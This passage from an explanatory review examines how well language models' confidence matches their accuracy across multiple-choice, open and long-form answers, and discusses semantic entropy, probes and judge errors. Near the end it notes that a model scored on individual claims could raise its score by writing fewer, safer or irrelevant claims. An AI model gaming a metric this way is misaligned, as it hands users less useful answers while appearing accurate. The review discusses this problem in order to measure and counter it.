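This is slightly worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving both letters 0.5. If the model lowered its 0.7 to 0.6 on these questions, the average loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest that any single value can achieve. The model can make this improvement without learning any new facts, by giving a slightly lower probability whenever it would have given 0.7. Training repeatedly makes changes that reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should have few such easy improvements left.

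Multiple-choice questions are a favourable case for calibration because an option letter is a single token, so the loss applies directly to the model's confidence in its answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar argument about whole texts. A model might give a combined probability of 0.7 to all the texts whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, when those texts make up 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down would then reduce the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum. The paper also notes that a model with no knowledge of language could be calibrated in this sense by giving every text the same probability.

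The argument fails if training rewards something else. Suppose a developer trains the same model by giving it 1 point for a right letter and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks its preferred letter with probability p, it earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) points on average. That is 0.52 points at p = 0.6 and 0.6 points at p = 1. The reward is highest when the model always picks its preferred letter, even though that letter is wrong 40% of the time. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) states that, in general, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, while a reward proportional to probability is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most common answer.

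*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with checkable answers the dominant way to train reasoning models, and cites evidence that it worsens calibration. To make agreement between a model's answers a better sign of correctness, the paper proposes an additional reward for right answers that agree with the model's other answers to the same question and for wrong answers that disagree with them.

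The same reasoning may explain why the 110-layer image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested was overconfident. Developers of image classifiers often care mainly about accuracy, so they keep training even when the loss on new images starts to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

### Extending the argument to free answers

When a question has no answer options, no single token contains the whole answer. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses sampled-answer confidence, which here estimates the total probability of the largest group of replies with the same meaning. The model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

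If the largest group of replies has a probability of 0.7 on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, the model could again reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every reply in that group.

The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely as the final answer, it has to change the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first one. Let g be the probability that the reply will end up in the largest group if the model writes a given token next. The adjustment then multiplies the token's probability by

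1 − g + kg,

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here k is the factor that reduces the weight of the whole group. To go from 0.7 to 0.6, k is about 0.64.

In the Paris example, a reply that starts with "Paris" will certainly be in the Paris group, so g is 1 and the token's probability falls by about 14% after rescaling. For "Rome", g is 0 and the probability rises by a third. A reply that starts with "The" could still end up in either group. If g is 0.7 for that token, its probability doesn't change, and the adjustment comes later in the sentence, when the model names a city.

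To make this adjustment, the model needs a good estimate of g at every step, including before it has written anything. It has to estimate how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't have to identify the right one. This seems easy for a question about a capital city, but for a maths problem that takes a page of working, the model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the working. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason step by step. They also don't predict it for models trained with rewards or preferences, because their argument depends on the logarithmic loss.

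### What is proved and what is conjectured?

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. These results hold for any way of grouping the answers, so calibration on lettered options is a special case.

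They also prove that the adjustment is simple for a model that has the values of g. It takes only a small calculation on top of the model's token probabilities, as in the formula above.

But neither proof shows that real training finds the adjustment. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes almost every improvement the model could easily learn, and that a model which can predict its own answers could easily learn this adjustment. Related theorems make both assumptions plausible, but the full argument from pretraining to calibration remains a conjecture.

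The theory also requires the test questions to resemble part of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because ordinary text repeats the misconceptions its questions cover. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when given lettered options. If both are right, good multiple-choice calibration on those questions is little evidence about calibration on open answers to the same questions.

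### Testing the theory

The experiments covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions had no answer options and came from two maths sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The researchers asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths sets only, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 replies to each question and tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style.

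Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models weren't better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that the calibration of option probabilities improved with model size. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

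The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern. The numbers are calibration errors from a smoothed version of ECE.

| | Base, one sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, one sentence | Post-trained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

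With reasoning, the base models' calibration errors rose roughly seven- to fourteenfold. The post-trained models had much larger errors than the base models on one-sentence answers, but somewhat smaller ones with reasoning. So reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse, and the theory doesn't imply that it must.

The base models were well calibrated on the same maths problems when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first, so maths itself wasn't the problem. On GSM8K, for example, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. Suppose that share is 60% on every question and the most common answer is always right. The model is then underconfident by 40 percentage points. But a single reply would be right 60% of the time, so a confidence of 0.6 is accurate for one reply. This matters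 for agents, which often get only one attempt at a task.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports the explanation based on the loss. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. He et al. had earlier found the same thing for Mistral on multiple-choice questions.

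Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models can predict their own answers. They gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of final answers that the original model would give. Where these predictions were accurate, the original model was well calibrated. The predictions were poor for step-by-step reasoning and for one-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration was poor in those cases too. This is the closest test of the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation across only 15 combinations of model and answer style.

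### What this means for agents

The theory gives a reason to expect that base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions will carry over to short open answers. The same training pressure should produce calibration in both, provided that the questions are of a familiar type and the model can predict what it will answer.

Agents usually meet neither of the main conditions, because developers build them from post-trained models and they reason at length and take many actions before they finish. A coding agent that hasn't yet opened the relevant files can hardly predict which patch it will write. An agent could still be well calibrated, for instance because its developers trained it to be, but its base model's good calibration on multiple-choice questions would be weak evidence of that.

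The theory also covers only sampled-answer confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues list as a limitation. Stated confidence can behave differently in the same model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on three datasets, asking them to list several possible answers before giving a confidence. After a temperature correction, the stated confidence was generally better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with less than half the ECE. Post-training can therefore make a model's option probabilities less calibrated without harming its stated confidence as much.

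## What happens to calibration when the answer options are removed?

The most direct test is to ask models the same questions with and without options. In one such test, which used the models' stated confidence, calibration was much worse without options, mostly because the models got far fewer answers right but were nearly as confident. Another experiment, which used a different confidence signal, found that calibration was better without options.

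### The same questions in two formats

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, both with and without answer options. SimpleQA normally has no options, so GPT-4o-mini wrote three plausible wrong answers to each question. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in both formats. With options, the prompt guaranteed that one of them was right.

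The last two columns of this table are estimates of average confidence, explained below. The other figures are Chhikara's.

| | Right, no options | ECE, no options | Right, four options | ECE, four options | Implied confidence, no options | Implied confidence, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
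| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 0.799 | 45.6% | 0.367 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o was almost perfectly calibrated with options and badly overconfident without them. The smaller models were badly calibrated in both formats. Options helped most on questions about people, where the average ECE fell from 0.72 to 0.22, and least on questions about places, where it fell from 0.64 to 0.32. Chhikara suggests that models often confuse people with similar names, and that a list of options helps the models tell them apart.

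### Accuracy changed, but confidence barely did

A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. For GPT-4o without options, the sum is 0.351 + 0.450 = 0.80. With options, its average confidence must have been between 0.70 and 0.77.

Providing answer options roughly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy, while its average confidence probably fell by a few points. The other models show the same pattern. This is inferred from the published figures and depends slightly on how the calculation treated questions that a model declined to answer. Excluding them would raise the estimates without options by at most 3 points.

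When GPT-4o was given answer options, its accuracy rose to about the level of confidence it was already stating without them, so its low ECE with options doesn't show that it adjusted its confidence to the format.

The prompts may partly explain why stated confidence was similar in both formats. Both included the same six example questions with the same confidence scores, such as 91 for naming Paris as the capital of France, and a model could have imitated those scores. In Wu and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on SimpleQA, accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 92% without options, well above the 80% here, so the prompt probably affects stated confidence.

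The size of the calibration error clearly did not transfer between formats, but the ranking of models mostly did. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE in both formats, followed by GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. But the three models ranked in the same order on accuracy, so their ECE ranking may be weak evidence about calibration itself.

A simple correction would also have failed. If a developer had measured each model's overconfidence with answer options and subtracted it from the confidence the model stated without them, all six models would still have been overconfident by 41 to 45 points. The correction for GPT-4o would have been less than 4 points, because the model was barely overconfident on the multiple-choice version.

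### Why one study found the opposite

In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 344 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care. Its ECE was 0.426 with four options, 0.304 when it answered freely in one sentence, and 0.276 on true-or-false versions of the questions. They concluded that multiple-choice prompts produced the most overconfidence.

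The difference in how confidence was measured could explain much of this. Li and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and computed the average token probability of each distinct answer, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. They then rescaled these averages to add up to 1. A model that gives the same answer every time therefore gets a confidence of 1, even if its token probabilities are low.

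A model is more likely to repeat an identical answer when it has options, because it can easily repeat the letter B but will often vary the wording of a sentence. For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues also summed the confidence of all answers that matched the same option. Their formula has no such step for free answers. Two paraphrases with similar token probabilities would each get about 0.5, even if the model gave the same content every time. The method therefore probably lowers confidence in free answers for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

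The options may also have been unusually hard to use. Li and colleagues always put the right answer last in their calibration tests, although they had found that models tend to favour earlier positions. In a separate test on the same set of questions, also with the right answer last, GPT-3.5-turbo chose it only 20.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model that confidently picks earlier options will look very overconfident in tests arranged this way.

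The confidence signal can matter this much even within one format. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of the same free answers after two different prompts. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset when the answers followed the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. When Kim and Kang gave the models options, changing the prompt usually had a much smaller effect, although the effect remained large for Qwen3.5-9B.

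Chhikara's result is a better guide to what happens when a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, because it covers six models and uses stated confidence. Li and colleagues compared calibration on only one older model and spread the 344 questions over 100 bins, so the exact ECE values are uncertain. But their result is a good reason not to assume that removing options increases overconfidence for every confidence signal.

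### How options help a model find the answer

Answer options give a model a chance to guess correctly. GPT-4o answered 35.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly without options. If it had kept those answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 51%, but it scored 73%. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives 29%, but it scored 44%. Blind guessing therefore explains less than half of GPT-4o's improvement and somewhat more than half of Llama's.

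The rest probably comes from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones. Ruling out one of four options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. The wrong options in Chhikara's test came from a fairly weak model, which may have made some of them easy to rule out.

On calculation problems, answer options can let a model choose correctly after a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares answers to identical problems in both formats. When a model's open-ended answer was far off, the model often calculated the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. Some replies stated that the calculated value wasn't among the options. If the nearest option is correct and the model is confident in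 it, multiple-choice scoring rewards that confidence, whereas open-ended scoring would mark the calculated value wrong.

The options can help in this way only if they include the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that models' token probabilities fell in most subjects when "none of the above" was the right answer. This suggests that their usual confidence depends partly on finding a suitable answer among the options.

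Answer options can also mislead a model. In Chhikara's experiments, they turned 137 of GPT-4o's right answers into wrong ones, or about 9%, and 62 of Llama 3 8B's roughly 207, or 30%. Chhikara concluded that larger models are more easily distracted. But GPT-4o had many more right answers to lose, and measured by the share lost, the smaller model was more easily distracted.

In a similar case from *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, all five commercial models answered one question correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given a list. Across all the matched questions, however, models succeeded only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%.

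### Does showing the alternatives lower confidence?

A person who feels sure of an answer may become less sure after reading three plausible alternatives. Options might improve a model's calibration in the same way, by presenting other possible answers. Once a researcher rescales the option probabilities, they also have to add up to 1, so a model can't give 0.9 to both A and B.

When a model states its confidence in each answer option separately, nothing forces the figures to add up to 100%, though they should if only one option can be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models this way on four-option MMLU questions. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented each answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented each answer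 as a user's.

The prompt included all four options each time, so showing a model the alternatives isn't enough to make its stated confidence consistent. This fits Chhikara's results, in which the options hardly affected the models' confidence.

Kim and Kang found a similar weakness on open questions. They gave models a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, the models gave a correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of the pairs, they gave both answers exactly the same confidence.

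*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this inconsistency to correct confidence when there are no options. The model writes alternative answers and rates its confidence in each separately. The method then divides the model's confidence in its original answer by the sum of its confidence in all the answers, including the original. For example, if a model gives 0.8 to its answer and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to three incompatible alternatives, the total is 2 and the corrected confidence is 0.4. The correction is useful because models are more willing to accept claims on topics where they are less accurate, so a high total is a sign that the model may not know the answer.

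### What happens with more options?

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) increased the number of possible answers to as many as 60, which might seem like a gradual way to turn a multiple-choice question into an open one. It put each candidate answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and computed the probability of the whole sentence. After rescaling, the highest probability served as the model's confidence. The models were never given a list, so they couldn't use the other options as hints.

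Next-token prediction models with fewer than a billion parameters had a much smaller calibration error when there were more answer options. Accuracy and confidence both fell, but confidence fell faster. The effect was weaker in larger next-token models and in models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words. In Qwen3.5-4B and the smaller BERT model, accuracy initially fell faster than confidence, so the error rose, then levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

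This seems to contradict Chhikara, who found that models did worse with no options than with four. But each new candidate in Kissling and colleagues' test takes probability away from the others, which automatically lowers confidence. A model that writes "85%" after an open answer doesn't have to divide probability among alternatives. Even a very long list of options is therefore a poor substitute for an open question if confidence is measured differently. Kissling and colleagues warn that their error values are unlikely to apply directly where there is no fixed set of answers.

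Smaller changes in the number of options have had mixed effects. Li and colleagues tested two, three and four options. Going from four to two lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's ECE from 0.492 to 0.280 on a set of school science questions, but raised it from 0.317 to 0.427 on a set of Chinese exam questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares four and five options on commonsense questions. The fifth option reduced accuracy in all three models tested, but its effect on confidence varied. Llama-3 8B spread its probability much more widely, while Qwen-2.5 7B spread it no more widely than before.

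### Do newer models still depend on options?

Chhikara's models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent comparisons mostly concern accuracy, but they show whether options still make questions easier.

Removing the options usually lowers accuracy on other benchmarks too, though by less than on SimpleQA. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that five models scored 9.2 percentage points higher on MMLU with options than without. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports results for 150 questions about the news, asked both with five options and with none. Removing the options reduced accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for the older GPT-4o-mini. If these models were equally confident in both formats, their overconfidence would increase by as much as their accuracy fell. On MMLU, that would be about 9 points, compared with roughly 40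 in Chhikara's test.

Open questions aren't always harder than multiple-choice ones. *ClinEdge* (2026) includes a small sample of six medical cases that seven models answered both with and without options. The verdict on a model's answer changed between formats in 16 of the 42 comparisons, and in ten of these the model passed only without options. On one cervical spine case, all seven models passed without options, but only one passed with them.

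Models can also be poorly calibrated when they are given answer options. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, measuring each model's option probabilities after it had reasoned, and found ECEs between 0.19 and 0.42. Adding accuracy to ECE again gives a rough estimate of average confidence, which was 92% to 99% across the five models, while their accuracy was only 51% to 80%.

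Ozaki and colleagues also found that the phrases associated with high or low confidence in the models' reasoning largely overlapped between multiple-choice questions and open tasks such as maths, translation and summarising. Confidence may therefore depend on similar wording in both settings, which would help explain why it changes so little when the format makes a task harder.

### Is it the format or the difficulty?

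Removing the answer options usually makes a question harder, and models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions. The higher ECE without options could be due to this difficulty rather than to the format.

A rough check of Chhikara's figures suggests that difficulty explains most of the gap. GPT-4o without options and GPT-4o-mini with options had fairly close accuracies (35% and 47%) and almost identical implied confidence. Across all twelve combinations of model and format, subtracting the accuracy from 0.82 gives the ECE to within 5 points, whether or not the model had options. However, the check compares different models, and the example scores in the prompts may have kept confidence artificially steady.

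Kissling and colleagues found similar calibration errors on two multiple-choice datasets. On the first, which has five options per question, GPT-2 Large got 49.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.33. On the second, which has four, OPT-6.7B got 49.3% right and had an error of 0.32. But both datasets had answer options, so this shows only that models with similar accuracy can have similar calibration errors on different questions.

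A better experiment would match accuracy across the two formats within a single model. A researcher could start with questions that the model answers both with and without options, then replace the easy wrong options with harder ones, such as the model's most common mistakes, until it was right equally often in both formats. The researcher would then measure the model's confidence on fresh attempts.

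Suppose a model answers 50% of open questions correctly, with an average confidence of 80%. Adding ordinary answer options raises its accuracy to 75%, and using harder options lowers it back to 50%. If the model's confidence is still 80% with the harder options, it is overconfident by 30 points in both formats, so difficulty explains the whole difference in overconfidence between open questions and ordinary multiple choice. If its confidence is 60% with the harder options, it is overconfident by only 10 points, and the other 20 points of its overconfidence on open questions would be due to the format.

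For some models, four options are too few to make multiple-choice questions as hard as open-ended ones. Llama 3 8B answered only 5% of the open-ended SimpleQA questions correctly, and blind guessing would score that low only with at least 20 options.

It may be easier to use tasks where options barely affect accuracy. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) had models answer questions about patients' records. Accuracy was similar in both formats, perhaps because the models could look up the answers. With options, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same accuracy (95.7% and 95.0%) but different calibration (ECEs of 0.123 and 0.039). Asking the same models to state their confidence in both formats would show whether removing the options changes calibration even when difficulty stays the same.

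## How is confidence checked when the answer is a long text?

Researchers usually split the text into single factual claims, attach a confidence to each claim and check each one against a source, because one probability for a whole page is hard to use. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) examines short biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. With about seven claims per biography, only about 8% of such biographies would be free of errors if the errors fell at random. A confidence of 0.08 that each biography is free of errors would then be accurate, but a reader still wouldn't know which claims to trust.

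A long text also has many acceptable versions. Two accurate biographies of the same person may share few facts, so even a model that knows the subject well gives any exact text a tiny probability. Comparing several samples doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues note that when a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, one version may describe the person's family and the next their profession. This difference reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention rather than whether the fact is true.

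### Splitting a text into claims

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, publish the instructions they used. One model splits the text into claims that each contain one checkable piece of information. Each claim must make sense by itself, so "she won it in 1998" must be rewritten to name the person and the prize. The model leaves out opinions and copies the exact words that each claim came from. A second model, the judge, accepts a claim only if every detail is supported.

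The judge also needs a rule for claims it can't verify. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only supported claims as correct. Under such a rule, a true claim that the source omits counts as a mistake, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

Researchers can apply the same confidence signals to individual claims in a long text as to short answers, but *DECK* (2026) lists two unsolved problems. Wording and order vary between samples, which makes claims hard to match, and the same claim can have different token probabilities depending on its wording.

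### Five claims in one biography

Suppose a model writes ten biographies, each with five claims: a birth year, a birthplace, a university, an employer and a prize. It gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, and 40 of the 50 claims are true, so its confidence in the claims is perfectly calibrated. The model also gives a confidence of 0.8 that each biography is free of errors. That confidence is calibrated only if the ten false claims are all in the same two biographies, leaving the other eight free of errors.

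| Where the false claims fall | Biographies without an error | Overconfidence in the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| One in each biography | 0 of 10 | 80 points |
| At random | about 3 of 10 | about 47 points |
| All five claims in two biographies | 8 of 10 | none |

If a model is 80% confident in each of five facts, multiplying the confidences gives 0.8⁵, or about a 33% chance that all five are right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors in real texts may well cluster, for example when a model confuses two people with the same name and gets most of the facts wrong. A reader who needs an error-free page therefore has to test confidence in whole pages separately.

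### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, the model answers a question several times, usually ten. Another model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then, summing over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If a model is asked for a birthplace ten times and answers Vienna eight times and Graz twice, the entropy of its answers is 0.50. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The full method weights the answers by their token probabilities, but simply counting them worked about as well.

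Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled-answer confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, 0.8 here, and found it well calibrated for base models' short answers. Entropy isn't a probability, so researchers usually score it by AUROC. On sentence-length answers, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning.

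For each claim in the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy over the six questions. This separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it takes 18 extra answers per claim, and the test covered only one model and 21 people.

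The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

### What semantic entropy misses

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five wrong answers all have the same meaning, so semantic entropy treats them as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues say their semantic entropy method targets arbitrary errors, not ones a model has learned from its training data.

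*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors in short answers when a model keeps repeating the same error. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated it. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The score can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look less reliable than errors that never vary. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

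Semantic entropy also detects common misconceptions poorly. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). A biography can contain both a popular myth that the model repeats in every sample and an obscure date that changes with each sample. Semantic entropy would probably catch only the error in the date.

When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers may be more likely to match one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one maths set, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The tests used maths and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on long texts is unknown.

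A second model can help detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues detected these errors better for all four models when they added a probe on a second model's activations.

### Do probes trained on short answers work on long texts?

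Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers from seven datasets, which included short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They then applied the probes to individual claims in texts about 500 people, places, books and other subjects. Three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters wrote the texts.

The most important choice was the probe's input. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B. In the first two columns, the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another. In the last column, it was trained on all seven datasets, and the AUROC is an average over eight sets of texts.

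| What the probe reads | New dataset, same format | New dataset, other format | Claims in long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state (the model's final internal activations) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Highest token probabilities at each layer | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Variation between layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

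The hidden-state probe scored 21 points lower on claims in long texts than on short answers in a familiar format, while the probe based on variation between layers scored 8 points lower. Success on exam questions was therefore a poor predictor of which probe would work on long texts.

Simple linear probes generally transferred better than more complex ones. Probes also worked better when their training labels came from a model judge rather than from word overlap with a reference answer. Asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before its answer usually made the probes worse, although longer reasoning sometimes restored their performance.

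However, the best probes barely beat a method that needs no training, which is to average the entropy of the token probabilities. This method scored 0.68 on Qwen's long texts, 0.61 on Gemma's and 0.66 on Llama's. The probe in the last row of the table scored 0.68, 0.59 and 0.66. The same kind of probe scored 0.64, 0.58 and 0.66 when trained on 256 claims from biographies instead of exam questions, so long texts on a different subject weren't better training material than short answers.

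Srey and colleagues report AUROC but not calibration error for long texts, so their results don't show whether calibration transferred. The probes' confidence would probably need correcting, because the share of true claims ranged from 33% in one set of Qwen's biographies to 95% in Gemma's texts about books.

### Training models to state confidence in long answers

Some papers on "open-ended generation" study short answers rather than long texts. *GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025), for example, uses the term for trivia and science questions.

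By contrast, in *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. The reward was logarithmic, so it penalized confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. The training texts all came from one dataset, and the table shows results on two other datasets, where each method rated the same fixed texts. The calibration error is a version of ECE that allows sentences to be partly true, and the rank correlation measures whether truer sentences got higher confidence.

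| Method | Error, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies | Error, PopQA | Rank correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.625 |
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.253 | 0.108 | 0.221 | 0.183 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.042 | 0.647 | 0.062 | 0.628 |

Agreement between samples ranked sentences about as well as the trained model did, but its calibration error was four to seven times as large. The trained model had an advantage because it learned from sentences with factuality labels. Simple recalibration of the agreement scores might have removed much of the difference in calibration error. When the trained model wrote its own biographies instead of rating fixed ones, its calibration error rose to 0.111.

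In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each. They first rewarded true claims and accurate confidence together. As more of the claims became true, the model learned to give almost every claim a high confidence, with about 95% above 0.9. They then trained the model to make true claims and to state accurate confidence separately. On biographies, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.438 to 0.189 and raised the share of true claims from 49% to 66%.

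The original model had a lower ECE on biographies, 0.124, although only 46% of its claims were true. But its confidence came from token probabilities rather than stated numbers, so the comparison involves both a different model and a different measure of confidence. The AUROC hardly differed (0.691 for the original model and 0.676 after training). On FactBench, a set of varied user requests, training raised the AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667, but the trained model would still rank a false claim above a true one about a third of the time.

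### When the judge makes mistakes

All these results depend on an automatic judge. Suppose a model gives a group of claims 0.95 confidence and 95% of them are true. If the judge errs at random on 10% of the claims, it will mark 86% as true, and the model will look overconfident by 9 points. If the model gives another group 0.2 confidence and 20% of them are true, the same judge will mark 26% as true, and the model will look underconfident by 6 points. Even random mistakes distort measured calibration, much as faulty answer keys do in tests of agents.

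AUROC is more robust to random mistakes by the judge. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that these mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. But if the judge's mistakes are related to the confidence scores, some methods will look better than they are. This could happen when the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence.

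A judge that works on short answers may fail on long texts. In Srey and colleagues' checks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with a human on 94% to 98% of short answers, but when it judged 104 claims about books, it marked every one true. Srey and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 Mini for the long texts because it agreed better with the human. Even so, the judge had reference evidence for only one of the nine sets of texts. For the other eight, it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

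### Why length distorts the results

Answer length can affect both the confidence score and the grade. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris", and a model gives each word a probability of 0.95. The answer "Paris" has a total probability of 0.95, while "The capital of France is Paris" has 0.74. The longer answer gets 0.29 on a common word-overlap score, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so it counts as wrong. The lower confidence then seems to have predicted a mistake, although both answers are right.

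Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real tests of question answering. When answers were graded by word overlap, answer length alone looked like a competitive measure of confidence. Length ranked last when the graders were model judges, which agreed better with human checks of 450 answers. They didn't test long texts, but they cite evidence of a similar length bias in the grading of summaries.

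Splitting a text into claims should reduce this problem, because claims are fairly short. But a model can then improve its score by writing fewer and safer claims, or by adding true statements that don't answer the question. Liu and Wang therefore penalised irrelevant claims during training and measured how many of the expected facts each answer included. A stricter training penalty on claims made the model more accurate, but its answers left out more of those facts.

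## Does calibration hold on harder or unfamiliar questions?

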